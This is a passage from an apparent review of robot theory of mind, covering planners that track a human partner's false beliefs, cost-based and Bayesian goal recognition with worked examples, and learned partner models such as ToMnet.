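The planner builds the third branch by tracing the false belief about salt back to the action that caused it and delaying that action until she returns. This works only if the relevant false belief concerns a single inferable fact and didn't exist at the start. In their experiments, Favier and colleagues kept a delayed branch only if it didn't make the person wait. Delay may suit a noisy kitchen, where speech is hard to follow, but the robot is idle for part of her absence.

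### What a success rate of 100% means

Favier and colleagues tested the 2022 planner on two tasks. In an earlier pasta task, only the robot could add salt. In the other task, a person and a robot prepared boxes. Both could put balls in a box, but only the robot could add a sticker and only the person could send the box. The researchers generated 512 initial states for each task, and in 448 of these the person's beliefs differed from the robot's.

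| Task | Success, old planner | Success, new planner | New plans that include communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 18.6% | 100% | 54.9% |
| Boxes | 25.0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Average | 21.8% | 100% | 61.9% |

In about four-fifths of the old planner's failures, the plan included an action that was impossible in the actual world or according to the other agent's beliefs. In one example, the person goes to the next room for pasta that someone has already moved to the kitchen. The remaining failures were deadlocks, such as when the person waits for the robot to add salt that is already in the pot.

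The old planner always succeeded in the 64 of 512 states where both agents began with the same beliefs. In the other 448, its average success rate works out to only about 11%. This is unsurprising because the planner had no general way to handle a false belief, so the comparison mainly confirms that the problem existed and that the new rules address it.

A plan counted as a success if every step was possible under the planner's own rules. The planner predicted what the person would notice, and the test assumed that she noticed it. In their 2023 paper, Favier and colleagues sketch proofs that the planner finds only workable plans, and finds one whenever one exists, as long as the underlying search is exhaustive. A score below 100% on solvable problems would therefore have suggested a programming error. The score doesn't measure how often a person who walks into a kitchen notices that the stove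 is on.

Although 87.5% of the problems began with a belief divergence, the robot had to speak in only 61.9% of the plans, mostly because the person could correct her beliefs by looking around. This rate depends on which facts the engineers marked as observable and on the initial states, which they generated by combining values. People in real kitchens may have a different mix of false beliefs. The 2023 paper used three tasks, including one on car maintenance, and the robot communicated in 72.6% of the plans. Allowing it to delay actions reduced this only slightly, to 68.1%.

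Favier and colleagues list other assumptions. The agents take turns to act, and the robot always knows the truth. Even if the person does something out of the robot's sight, the planner gives the robot the correct result. A modeller has to supply both task networks, the starting beliefs, and the place and type of every fact. In the 2022 version, someone also had to update facts by hand when their place changed, for example when a person carried a cup into another room. In the 2023 version, an action's effects can change a fact's place.

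The planner also assumes that a person who has been away believes nothing has changed except what she can see. It gives each fact a single value in its estimate of her beliefs, so it can represent her as right or wrong about the salt but not as unsure, although someone who left a robot working in her kitchen would probably wonder what had changed.

### Representing what she is unsure about

Dynamic epistemic logic can represent this kind of uncertainty. It describes a situation as a set of possible worlds, one of them actual. For each agent, links connect each world to the worlds the agent considers possible from there. An agent believes the salt is in the pot if it is there in every world she considers possible, and is unsure if it is there in only some of them. The same links represent beliefs about beliefs. To find out what Anne thinks Sally believes, a program follows Anne's links from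 the actual world, then Sally's links from each world it reaches.

Dissing and Bolander (2020) used this logic on Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. When someone acts, their program makes two copies of the set of worlds and applies the action's effects to only one. Links for people who saw the action stay within the changed copy, while links for people who missed it lead from the changed copy to the unchanged one. In a Sally-Anne test with coloured cubes, a cube ends up in box 2 in the actual world, but Sally's link leads to a world where it is still in box 1.

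Fifty people who were unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 runs. The robot identified the false belief correctly every time, but in most runs someone had to repeat at least one action because the robot hadn't detected it. Usually people had moved the cubes too fast, which blurred the printed markers in the camera images. The robot's logic worked when it detected the events correctly, but a partner at home won't know that she needs to repeat an action.

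Dissing and Bolander also devised a second-order task. A leaves the room, B moves a cube from box 1 to box 2 and leaves, and C moves it back. A then returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again. A and B both correctly believe the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly without task-specific programming. Devin's system could not have represented these beliefs about beliefs, because it stops at first-order beliefs.

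The robot could also use this record to decide when to speak. If someone said she had come to pick up a certain cube, the robot told her where it was only if she had a false belief about its location. It treated a hand reaching for a box as a sign that she wanted something she thought was inside. Dissing and Bolander describe these methods as very simple. They also assume that the robot is never wrong, and their logic can't model a person who gives up a false belief after hearing the truth.

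The main addition to planning is a perspective shift, which Bolander (2021) explains in *Theory of Mind and Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* with the example of a cube in one of two boxes. The robot knows that the cube is in box 1, the person doesn't, and the goal is for her to hold it. The planner allows an action only if it is possible in every world that the acting agent considers possible. It therefore won't simply have her take the cube from box 1, as a planner that ignored her knowledge might, because she has no reason to choose that box. The robot can instead fetch the cube for her or tell her where it is. If talking takes less effort than moving things, the best plan is to tell her.

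Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner of this kind and tried it on a Pepper robot. Their motivating example is a person who asks a robot to help find her glasses. If she picks them up herself, a robot following the fixed plan "find the glasses, then announce where they are" might still tell her they are in her hands. A robot whose goal is for her to know where the glasses are can recognise that she already knows. In one task, the robot and a person were each looking for a cube in one of four boxes. The robot looked in the two boxes it could reach and spoke only if it found the person's cube.

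However, this planner represents knowledge and uncertainty but not false beliefs, so it can't plan for someone like Sally. It also allows only one agent to act at a time, so Pepper's lights turned green when it was the person's turn. Favier and colleagues also object that engineers have to write each action's effects on people's beliefs into the action's description. For walking into a kitchen, this could mean listing everything a person would notice there.

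### Telling her, waiting to be asked, or letting her watch

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) adds possible worlds to HATP/EHDA and keeps its automatic rules about places and observable facts. The planner has a model of the robot, a model of the person and a model of the robot as the person imagines it. It uses the third to work out what she thinks the robot may have done while she was away. Shekhar and colleagues assume that she knows the robot's tasks and abilities and can be wrong only about the state of the world.

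The main example is a sorting task with two boxes and cubes on two tables, a main one and a second one. All the cubes from one table have to go into the same box, but it can be either box. Suppose a red cube is on the main table and a white cube is on the second, and the person goes to fetch the white one. As she walks away, the robot may pick up the red cube or do nothing, so she considers two worlds possible. By the time she has picked up the white cube, she considers four possible, because the red cube could be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2.

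When she returns, she can see that the red cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, so the planner removes those two worlds. If the boxes are transparent, she can also see which one holds the red cube, and she puts the white cube in the other. If they are opaque, two worlds remain. She doesn't know which box is empty, but she knows that the robot does.

The robot can tell her that box 2 is empty, or wait for her to ask. If there is also a yellow cube on the main table, the robot can instead hold on to it until she returns, then put it in box 1 while she watches. Since the red and yellow cubes have to go together, she can work out that the red one is in box 1 too, even though she didn't see it moved.

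The 2023 planner would have made the robot speak as soon as she came back, because it would have predicted that she would act on an outdated belief and put the white cube in box 1. The 2024 planner predicts that she will realise she doesn't know which box to use, and will ask or wait. Neither paper tests whether people behave as its planner predicts. A distracted person may well act on what she last saw, in which case a robot that waits for her question would wait too long.

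The search also takes much longer. Shekhar and colleagues put the worst case at O(b × m^K), where b is the number of choices the person has, m is the number the robot has at each step while she is away, and K is the most actions the robot can take before she returns. With three choices per step, raising K from 2 to 4 would raise m^K from 9 to 81.

| Task | K | States explored | Most worlds in one state | Planning time |
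|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 236 | 4 | 14 seconds |
| Three cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 2,003 | 7 | 16 minutes |
| Three cubes, opaque boxes | 4 | 5,607 | 14 | 3.5 hours |
| Cooking | 2 | 603 | 3 | 38 seconds |
| Cooking | 4 | 1,800 | 5 | 9 minutes |

The robot does this planning before the task begins, and the program is a Python prototype, so faster code would help. It wouldn't remove the exponential growth, though, and a task with three cubes is very small. Shekhar and colleagues say they intend the method for short face-to-face interactions.

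Bolander and colleagues wrote an algorithm that simplifies some problems by merging worlds when the difference between them no longer affects what anyone knows. In a test where two agents took turns flipping a coin in private, the number of worlds stayed at two with merging, but doubled with each flip without it. In a path-finding task, the algorithm found nothing to merge and only added running time. How well it would work in a kitchen probably depends on how many past events still affect what someone needs to know.

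### Tests with people

Later work at LAAS dealt with turn-taking. In *A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action*, Favier and Alami (2024) let the robot and the person act at the same time. The planner prepares a suitable robot action for each thing the person might do, including nothing, and the robot adapts to her choice as she makes it. A 2026 talk, *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation*, covers this model and the work on diverging beliefs.

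In their 2025 presentation, Favier and colleagues report testing the concurrent planner with 25 participants, who stacked coloured cubes with a simulated robot. In one condition the participant could act first and the robot adapted, while in the other the robot always took the initiative. Participants were told to finish either the whole task or just their own part early, and the robot's estimate of this preference was sometimes wrong.

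When the estimate was right, the robot that took the initiative did slightly better than the one that adapted to people, but the difference was not significant. When the estimate was wrong, the robot that took the initiative kept people busy for significantly longer, and they rated its actions as less appropriate and less accommodating. A wrong estimate hardly affected the robot that adapted.

The study concerned wrong estimates of preferences, though, not of beliefs. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test the possible-worlds planner, and wrote in 2024 that they were evaluating that planner separately. The 2025 presentation includes no results from testing the belief rules with people. Such a test could measure how often a person who comes back to the table asks which box is empty, and how often she puts the white cube in one without asking.

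## Inferring the goal from a fixed list

Devin's robot and the planners that followed it start from a goal the robot already knows. But a person who walks into a kitchen and opens a cupboard usually hasn't told the robot her goal. Some researchers handle this with a method between hand-written libraries and learned models. Engineers still list the goals she might have, but the robot infers from her actions how probable each one is. For example, it might infer that she is probably making tea but possibly coffee.

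### The goal recognition problem

Planning researchers call this task goal recognition. A problem has four parts:

- a domain, which lists the facts that can be true or false and the possible actions, each with preconditions, effects and a cost
- an initial state, meaning the facts that are true at the start
- the candidate goals, each a set of facts, with a prior probability for each goal
- the observations, a sequence of the person's actions, which may have gaps

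The solution is a probability for each goal, given the observations.

Earlier programs matched the observations to a library of recipes. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), such libraries can be tedious to write and may be incomplete. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), kept the list of goals but dropped the recipes. Their program uses a planner to construct plans for each goal from the action descriptions, so it can recognise a way of making tea that no engineer wrote down. It can also handle someone who wants tea and toast at once, because a planner can find a joint plan for both, whereas it is unclear when two recipes from a library can be combined into one plan.

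Their first version, from 2009, kept a goal only if the observations fitted an optimal plan for it, so a single detour could rule out the person's real goal. The 2010 version gives every goal a probability instead.

### From plan costs to probabilities

For each goal G and observed sequence O, the planner works out two costs. The first, c(G, O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes the observed actions in order. The second, c(G, ¬O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without doing so. The difference between them measures how much of a detour the observed actions would be for someone with that goal:

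Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)

Ramírez and Geffner assume that a course of action becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises:

P(O | G) = α × exp(−β × c(G, O))

P(¬O | G) = α × exp(−β × c(G, ¬O))

Here β is a positive number that expresses how strongly people prefer cheap plans, and α is a scaling constant. The person either acts as observed or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 1. That determines α and gives:

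P(O | G) = exp(−β × c(G, O)) ÷ [exp(−β × c(G, O)) + exp(−β × c(G, ¬O))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−β × c(G, O)) leaves:

P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(βΔ))

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior probability of each goal.

Suppose a person opens the left-hand cupboard, which holds cups and tea. She could also make tea with supplies from the pantry, which is further away. The coffee and some more cups are in the right-hand cupboard. With β = 1 and equal priors, the calculation might go as follows:

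| Goal | Cheapest plan that opens the left cupboard | Cheapest plan that doesn't | Δ | P(O given goal) | P(goal given O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Coffee | 7 | 6 | +1 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The inferred probability is sensitive to β. With the same costs, the probability of tea would be about 0.54 if β were 0.1 and 0.99 if β were 5.

Ramírez and Geffner compare c(G, O) with the cost of the best plan that doesn't fit the observations, rather than the best plan of any kind. They explain why with an agent on a grid that can move only horizontally or vertically. It has three possible goals, all somewhere above it, and its first move is up. That move is on a shortest path to every goal, so comparing with the best plan of any kind can't separate them. But the move is necessary for a shortest path only if the goal is directly overhead, since an agent heading for a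 goal up and to the left could have gone left first. Comparing with plans that don't include the move therefore makes the goal directly overhead more probable.

In one example, an agent in an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals wanders to goal E by a route that isn't the shortest path to any of them. The 2009 method would have ruled out all six. The 2010 method updates each goal's probability as the agent moves. It rates A, B and C most likely for the first three steps, then C and D after step seven, and E alone after step eleven.

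The formula compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. This approximation can distort the result because it ignores how many plans of each kind there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half, although one quarter would be more reasonable.

### Accuracy, speed and landmarks

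Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six domains, with 15 problems at each level of observation. In the kitchen domain, the program was given some of the objects a person took and the appliances they used, and had to decide whether the person was preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner. In another domain, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. They compared a planner that guarantees an optimal plan with a fast one that stops at the first plan it finds.

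| Domain | Share of actions sampled | True goal ranked top, optimal planner | Time | True goal ranked top, fast planner | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 10% | 88% | 78 s | 88% | 1.6 s |
| Kitchen | 50% | 100% | 219 s | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Words | 10% | 100% | 1,184 s | 0% | 53 s |
| Words | 50% | 100% | 1,423 s | 54% | 53 s |

The 100% score for words at the lowest level of observation overstates how well the method singled out the right word, because an average of six words tied for first place. The actions also came from computed plans, not people. In four of the domains these plans were optimal, which is the kind the formula favours, but in the kitchen they were suboptimal.

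The main practical difficulty is speed. The program runs the planner twice for every goal, so 20 words require 40 searches. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes even fast planners as too slow for most real-time uses. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), an adapted version of the planner-based approach was highly accurate but took up to 30 times as long as a method designed to update its estimate after each action.

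A faster alternative uses landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point, or actions that every such plan must include. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) scores each goal by how many of its landmarks the person has already achieved. A program can find each goal's landmarks beforehand and check them off as the person acts, so it doesn't have to search for new plans. On the domains tested, planner-based recognition took between two and about ten times as long and was less accurate. Their speed also makes landmarks a useful baseline for language models that infer goals.

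However, a landmark score is not a probability. Suppose making tea always requires a kettle, a cup and a tea bag, and making coffee always requires a kettle, a cup, coffee and sugar. Someone who has taken the kettle and the cup has achieved two of three landmarks for tea and two of four for coffee. Tea scores higher only because its list is shorter, although both actions are equally useful for either drink. The cost-difference formula would leave the two goals equally probable.

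### Inferring what she believes as well

Cognitive scientists reached a similar method by asking how people understand each other's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the principle of rationality, the expectation that people will plan approximately rationally to achieve their goals, given their beliefs. Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from a person's actions to the goal they were planned to achieve. Their model represents the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the current state is fully known. The model gives better actions a higher probability without assuming that people always choose the best one.

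Baker and colleagues compared the model with people's judgments about animated figures moving through simple mazes. They also tested versions of the model in which a figure could change its goal or pursue a subgoal. The results supported the view that people's inferences about goals are approximately rational, at least in mazes.

Both the 2009 model and Ramírez and Geffner's formula assume that the person knows the true state of the world, and the inference can go badly wrong when she doesn't. In the earlier example, the person returns from a phone call and picks up the brush, not knowing that the robot has swept the table. From the true state, her goal of a clean table needs no further actions, so picking up the brush is a detour with Δ = +1 and a likelihood of 0.27. If the robot plans from her beliefs instead, every plan for a clean table includes picking up the brush, so the cost of avoiding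 that action is infinite, Δ is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1. Her action is rational given her false belief, but a robot that ignores the belief will count the action as evidence against her real goal.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, therefore infer beliefs and desires together:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

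The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The brush example uses the earlier figures of 0.6 for the table and 0.4 for tea. Suppose the robot also thinks there is an 80% chance that she believes the table is unswept, whichever goal she has.

| Her goal | Her belief about the table | Prior | P(picks up brush) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the table | Unswept | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.90 |
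| Finish the table | Clean | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Make tea | Unswept | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| Make tea | Clean | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Adding the first two rows gives a probability of about 0.92 that she wants to finish the table. Adding the two rows with "unswept" gives a probability of 0.96 that she has missed the sweeping, up from 0.80. A robot using Devin's rules estimates what a person knows from what she could see or hear. Joint inference lets a robot also use what she does.

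In the 2011 experiment, a hungry student walks around a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, one of them hidden behind a building. Three trucks visit the campus: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. The student passes the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck and walks back to the Korean one. The model infers that he probably wanted the Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene, and had hoped to find it behind the building.

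Baker and colleagues analysed ratings from 16 people, who judged how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the hidden spot. The full model matched these judgments substantially better than two simpler ones. In one, the student knew where every truck was, and in the other, he had beliefs but never updated them. A later version of the model, described in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), also inferred what the person had perceived.

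These experiments measured agreement with human observers, and the animated students had no real desires that the model could get right or wrong. The experiments are good evidence about how people attribute mental states, but a robot has to be right about what a particular partner wants. The method also takes a lot of computation. The 2011 model allowed seven strengths of desire for each of three trucks, or 343 combinations, and needed an approximate POMDP solution for each one.

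The model includes a small probability that the student misses something in plain view, unlike the line-of-sight rules in Leonardo and in Devin's robot.

### From inference to help

The LAAS architecture includes a version of this idea. Devin and colleagues describe a probabilistic network linking the context, the person's possible intentions, her actions and the sensor readings. Each intention has its own Markov decision process, which predicts what a rational person with that intention would do next. The robot runs these processes from its estimate of her beliefs, not from the true state of the world. Devin and colleagues report no experiment on this component.

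*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* uses a Pepper robot to recognise a goal and then help with it. It builds on the recogniser from *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), which recast plan recognition under different beliefs as a problem that existing epistemic planners could solve. Unlike Bolander's planner, it allows for false beliefs.

In the main example, Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves the kitchen. Bob moves the bowl to cabinet 2 and leaves too. Alice comes back and takes a can of soup from cabinet 3. The robot then goes through three steps:

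1. It runs a planner twice for each goal on its list, using Alice's estimated beliefs. Taking the soup would be a wasted step if she wanted coffee, so it concludes that she is making soup and will look for the bowl in cabinet 1.
2. It plans for the same goal from its own beliefs and finds that she should look in cabinet 2.
3. It searches for something it can do so that, by its estimate, it and Alice agree about which of these plans will work. It can tell her where the bowl is or move the bowl back.

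The third step follows *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, which deals with false beliefs about whether a plan will succeed. Taken literally, it also allows a useless solution in which the robot tells Alice that the bowl isn't in cabinet 1 and then hides it somewhere else, so that they agree neither plan works. Shvo and colleagues had to add a requirement that at least one plan works and that both agents believe it does.

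In a user study, participants (80, judging by the published statistics) watched videos of three scenarios with either this robot or one with a deficient theory of mind. In every scenario, those who saw the full system gave higher ratings for recognising, predicting and adapting to people's thoughts, and for helpfulness (p < 0.001). For helpfulness in the kitchen, the ranks imply that a random viewer of the full system would give a higher rating than a random viewer of the deficient one about 86% of the time, if ties count as half.

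The ratings show that viewers appreciated the behaviour, but not that a robot could produce it unaided in a home. The researchers hard-coded Pepper's arm movements, and in one scenario they paused the recording to put a phone charger in its hand. Each scenario had its own program for detecting events, which assumed, for instance, that someone close enough to the charger was picking it up. In a scenario about keeping a secret, they gave the robot the person's goal instead of having it infer one. Goal recognition took less than 1.5 seconds in the small domains but could take minutes in larger ones.

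Knowing someone's goal isn't always enough to help them. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) compares a robot that reasons about intentions with one that reasons about possible futures. The first robot has a list of four goals: going hiking, walking the dog, watching television and reading. It picks the goal with the shortest remaining plan and does the next step itself, or does nothing if two goals tie. The second robot ignores goals, predicts how the situation may develop and looks for actions that would prevent undesirable states.

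In a simulated scenario, a man collects a backpack, and the first robot infers that he is going hiking. It brings him his water bottle and, once he also has the compass, tells him he is ready to leave, even though hail is possible. The second robot warns him about the weather and deals with the breakfast dishes, but doesn't help him pack. A combined robot scores the suggestions from both methods on one scale. Bringing the bottle scores 0.5 and dealing with the dishes scores 0.4, so it brings the bottle and then warns him about the hail.

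Buyukgoz and colleagues simulated only this one scenario, without participants. They note that a slightly stronger dislike of dirty dishes would have reversed the first choice. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the two methods fail differently. A robot may infer the right goal and still help someone towards an outcome he would want to avoid.

A robot that does nothing when two goals tie also fails to use what it knows. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance*, built an assistant that chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the candidate goals. For example, if a person probably wants tea but may want coffee, the assistant could fetch a cup, which is useful for both. It used a language model to judge how likely an instruction would be under each plan, and inverse planning for the rest of the inference.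 In two simulated domains, it was significantly more accurate and helpful than GPT-4V, a language model with vision, and its judgments came close to those of human raters.

Other systems use inferred goals to decide what to say. *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) infers the goals of several agents, then gives them feedback on how to help one another. *GOMA* (2024) has a robot compare its own mental state with a person's to choose what is worth telling them.

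### The case for a fixed list, and what it leaves to engineers

The strongest argument for this approach is that it can infer a lot from very little data. Ramírez and Geffner's program needs no recordings of the person, and a new goal can be added as one more entry on the list if the existing actions can reach it. The robot also gets a plan along with the goal, so it can predict the person's next step and check whether a false belief will make the plan fail.

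The method also makes the robot's uncertainty explicit. A robot that assigns tea a probability of 0.77 and coffee 0.23 can ask, wait or do something useful for both, options it would have no reason to consider if it had settled on tea. As with Devin's rules, an engineer can trace a wrong estimate to its source, here the priors, the plans or their costs.

These probabilities still depend on numbers that someone chose. The kitchen domain published with *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* assigns a cost of 7 to opening a cupboard and 1 to taking an object. With β = 1, opening one unnecessary cupboard would reduce the odds of the observed actions by a factor of about 1,100, while taking one unnecessary object would reduce them by a factor of less than 3. Ramírez and Geffner tested whether the true goal received the highest probability, which doesn't show that a goal with a probability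 of 0.77 is correct 77% of the time.

Engineers also have to supply the candidate goals, the action descriptions and the program that turns camera images into observed actions. To infer beliefs as well, they need a list of what the person might believe and a rule for what she could have perceived. The robot can't recognise a goal that isn't on the list, and if the person often acts against her own interests, the cost formula will lead to wrong inferences. The costs and β are probably the easiest parts to replace with data, since recordings of people in kitchens would show how often they open a cupboard they don't need.

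## Learning a partner model from observed behaviour

Recordings of people in kitchens could reveal their habits as well as how much effort it takes to open a cupboard. One person has coffee with cream at eight, and another has tea at ten and leaves the cup on her desk until evening. Such habits are too many and too personal for an engineer to write down, and they change. A robot that learned a partner model by watching someone could pick up that person's habits without anyone describing them.

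Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, apply this argument to goal recognition. A program that gives everyone the same goal probabilities can't use the time of day to predict a person's eight o'clock coffee, and it can't predict the cream before the person adds it. They also cite research which found that people would rather have a robot learn their habits by watching than keep giving it instructions.

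Learning could also replace the engineer-written rules that Leonardo, Devin's robot and the LAAS planners all used to determine what a person sees or infers. In principle, a network could work out from behaviour alone when someone is acting on outdated information. The best-known early attempt did this for simulated agents.

### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, a neural network that predicts the behaviour of agents it did not see in training. They trained it by meta-learning. In each round, the network receives a few past episodes from one agent and predicts what that agent will do in a new one. Over many rounds, its weights come to encode what the agents have in common, much like a prior in Bayes' rule, while the past episodes supply what is particular to each agent.

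ToMnet has three parts:

- The character network turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together: e_char = f(episode 1) + … + f(episode n).
- The mental-state network does something similar for the current episode, given the character: e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char).
- The prediction network combines both results with the current state. It gives a probability for each possible next action, for each object the agent might take and for each place it might visit.

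Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to what the agent did. For actions, the loss is −log P(action taken). The network gets no labels for characters or mental states during training, and the names "character" and "mental state" only describe the input each part receives.

The agents moved around an 11 by 11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. Some moved at random, and others planned the best route to a favourite object. The most complex were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Some of these were blind, some could see the 5 by 5 area around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory.

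ToMnet's action loss on reinforcement-learning agents absent from its training data was 0.73 with the character and mental-state networks and 1.12 without them. Adding the networks raised the typical probability assigned to the agent's true next move from about 0.33 to 0.48, compared with 0.20 for an even guess among the five moves. When Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced the agent's character representation with a different agent's, the loss rose to 1.69, slightly worse than an even guess. A robot that mistakes one household member for another might therefore do better with no personal model.

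ToMnet also sorted the sighted agents without memory into two groups that its designers had not noticed, those that followed walls on their right and those that followed walls on their left. An engineer could not have written this distinction into a library of behaviours, because nobody knew about it.

### The false-belief test

Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents with memory and a 5 by 5 view in their version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent saw its preferred blue object, but had to visit a star before coming back for it. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent saw the swap if the blue object had been within two squares of the star, and then became much less likely to turn back. Otherwise, it headed for the old location, as Sally does.

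ToMnet's input included the whole grid and every swap, yet it still predicted that an agent would go back to the old location after a swap outside the agent's view. The result was much the same when the training data contained no swaps, so the network had not simply memorised how agents behave after one. It had learned from ordinary behaviour that agents act on what they have seen, without being given a rule about lines of sight.

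ToMnet learned a softer boundary than the real one. It predicted that distant swaps would slightly affect an agent's next move, when they had no effect. That was an error for these agents, but a soft boundary might suit people better than Leonardo's rule does. A network would need data from people to learn how soft the boundary should be.

To make the agents' beliefs explicit, Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. This worked on the grid, but the researchers did not expect it to scale in this form, because a robot has no such access to a person's beliefs and can't predict her beliefs about every aspect of the world.

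All the agents ToMnet observed were programs. For the false-belief test, it trained on 40 agents and was tested on 40 others of the same design, which differed mainly in the random seeds used to train them. In the experiment with random agents, its predictions were worse for a type of agent it had not trained on. ToMnet also had a complete view of every state and action, which a physical robot often lacks, as Bianco and Ognibene pointed out in 2019.

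### Learning from images and from itself

A grid gives the network the exact position of everything. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) used images instead. Their observer received a single image of a scene containing another robot and had to produce an image of what that robot would go on to do. It succeeded 98.5% of the time without any symbolic facts about the scene. A follow-up, *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), used a game of visual hide-and-seek and reported predictions up to 25 seconds ahead.

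This avoids the printed tags and object models that Lemaignan and colleagues needed, and the work of turning images into facts. But the partner whose behaviour the network learned was again a machine in a simple scene, and robots are more consistent than people. A predicted image also doesn't show why the partner will act that way, so it is little help to a robot deciding what to tell the partner.

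Another line of work deals with the missing belief reports. Rabinowitz and colleagues noted that people have some access to their own mental states and might learn from them. Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, tried this with a simplified ToMnet. Their agent searches a grid for a target that it can see only from nearby. Its planner keeps a probability for every square where the target might be, so the agent can record its own beliefs along with its moves. A separate network trains on these records and then predicts the targets and beliefs of others from up to five of their past steps.

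Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, use the term "like-them" for the assumption that other agents doing a similar task will have mental states like the ones the observer had. Leonardo ran its own software on other people's viewpoints, whereas this approach uses the agent's experience only as training data.

Bianco and Ognibene tested whether learning to predict beliefs helps a network predict goals. They trained one network to predict both and another to predict only goals. With four possible targets, a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

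| Training runs | All cases, with beliefs | All cases, without | Target out of view, with beliefs | Target out of view, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 59.3% | 61.5% | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| 450 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 58.2% | 51.1% |
| 750 | 69.5% | 67.6% | 57.1% | 51.6% |
| 9,000 | 72.4% | 71.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |

Learning about beliefs helped most while the agent was still searching for its target. In that phase it added 7 percentage points after 450 runs, but with 9,000 runs the simpler network was slightly better. Bianco and Ognibene think the extra task stops the network from memorising a small training set, which matters less when there is plenty of data. If so, learning about beliefs is mainly a way to cope with scarce data. A robot with a new partner has little data, but the extra task did not help with only 150 runs either.

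The layout of the objects affected accuracy more than the choice of network. If the agent had already passed the three wrong objects, both networks identified the target at least 97% of the time. If the wrong objects lay in line with a target that was out of view, both fell below 18%, which is worse than guessing, and more training did little to help. A robot faces the same difficulty when someone walks towards a kettle, a toaster and a bread bin in a row.

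Bianco and Ognibene also tested the networks on agents that planned less thoroughly and took up to four times as long to find the target. For networks with 3,600 training runs, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 68.5%. Their conclusion that the benefit of learning about beliefs carries over to different agents holds for networks with 750 training runs, but with 3,600 the benefit was no longer statistically significant for any of the weaker planners. All the agents also did the same task with the same kind of planner, whereas a person might take a phone call, follow a morning routine or change their mind, and a robot's records of its own searches include no examples of this.

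### How much data a home can provide

ToMnet's main experiments used 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples in all. A home robot has far less to learn from. Patel and Chernova's example day of simulated household activity contains 68 object moves, so a month of such days would give about 2,000.

Recordings of other people could fill part of the gap, but Bianco and Ognibene objected in 2019 that people choose the camera positions, so the view may differ completely from a robot's. There may be no recordings at all of rare events such as disasters. The robot's own observations show the right person from the right viewpoint, which is a good reason to start with something she does every day.

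### Three levels of initiative

Routine prediction learns from a record of where a person puts things and when, then predicts what she will move next. Unlike ToMnet, a robot that uses these predictions also acts on them, and its actions change what she does. Patel and Chernova's 2026 study focuses on this effect.

They first distinguish three levels of proactivity by what the robot knows:

| Level | Knows her goal | Knows how she will pursue it | Typical setting |
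|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Yes | Yes | A production line with a fixed order of steps |
| Collaborative | Yes | No | Joint assembly of a known product |
| Unprompted | No | No | Help at home without instructions |

Devin's robot fits best at the collaborative level, because someone gives it the goal and it adapts to what the person does. Patel and Chernova focus on the unprompted level, the only one where a person doesn't need to delegate.

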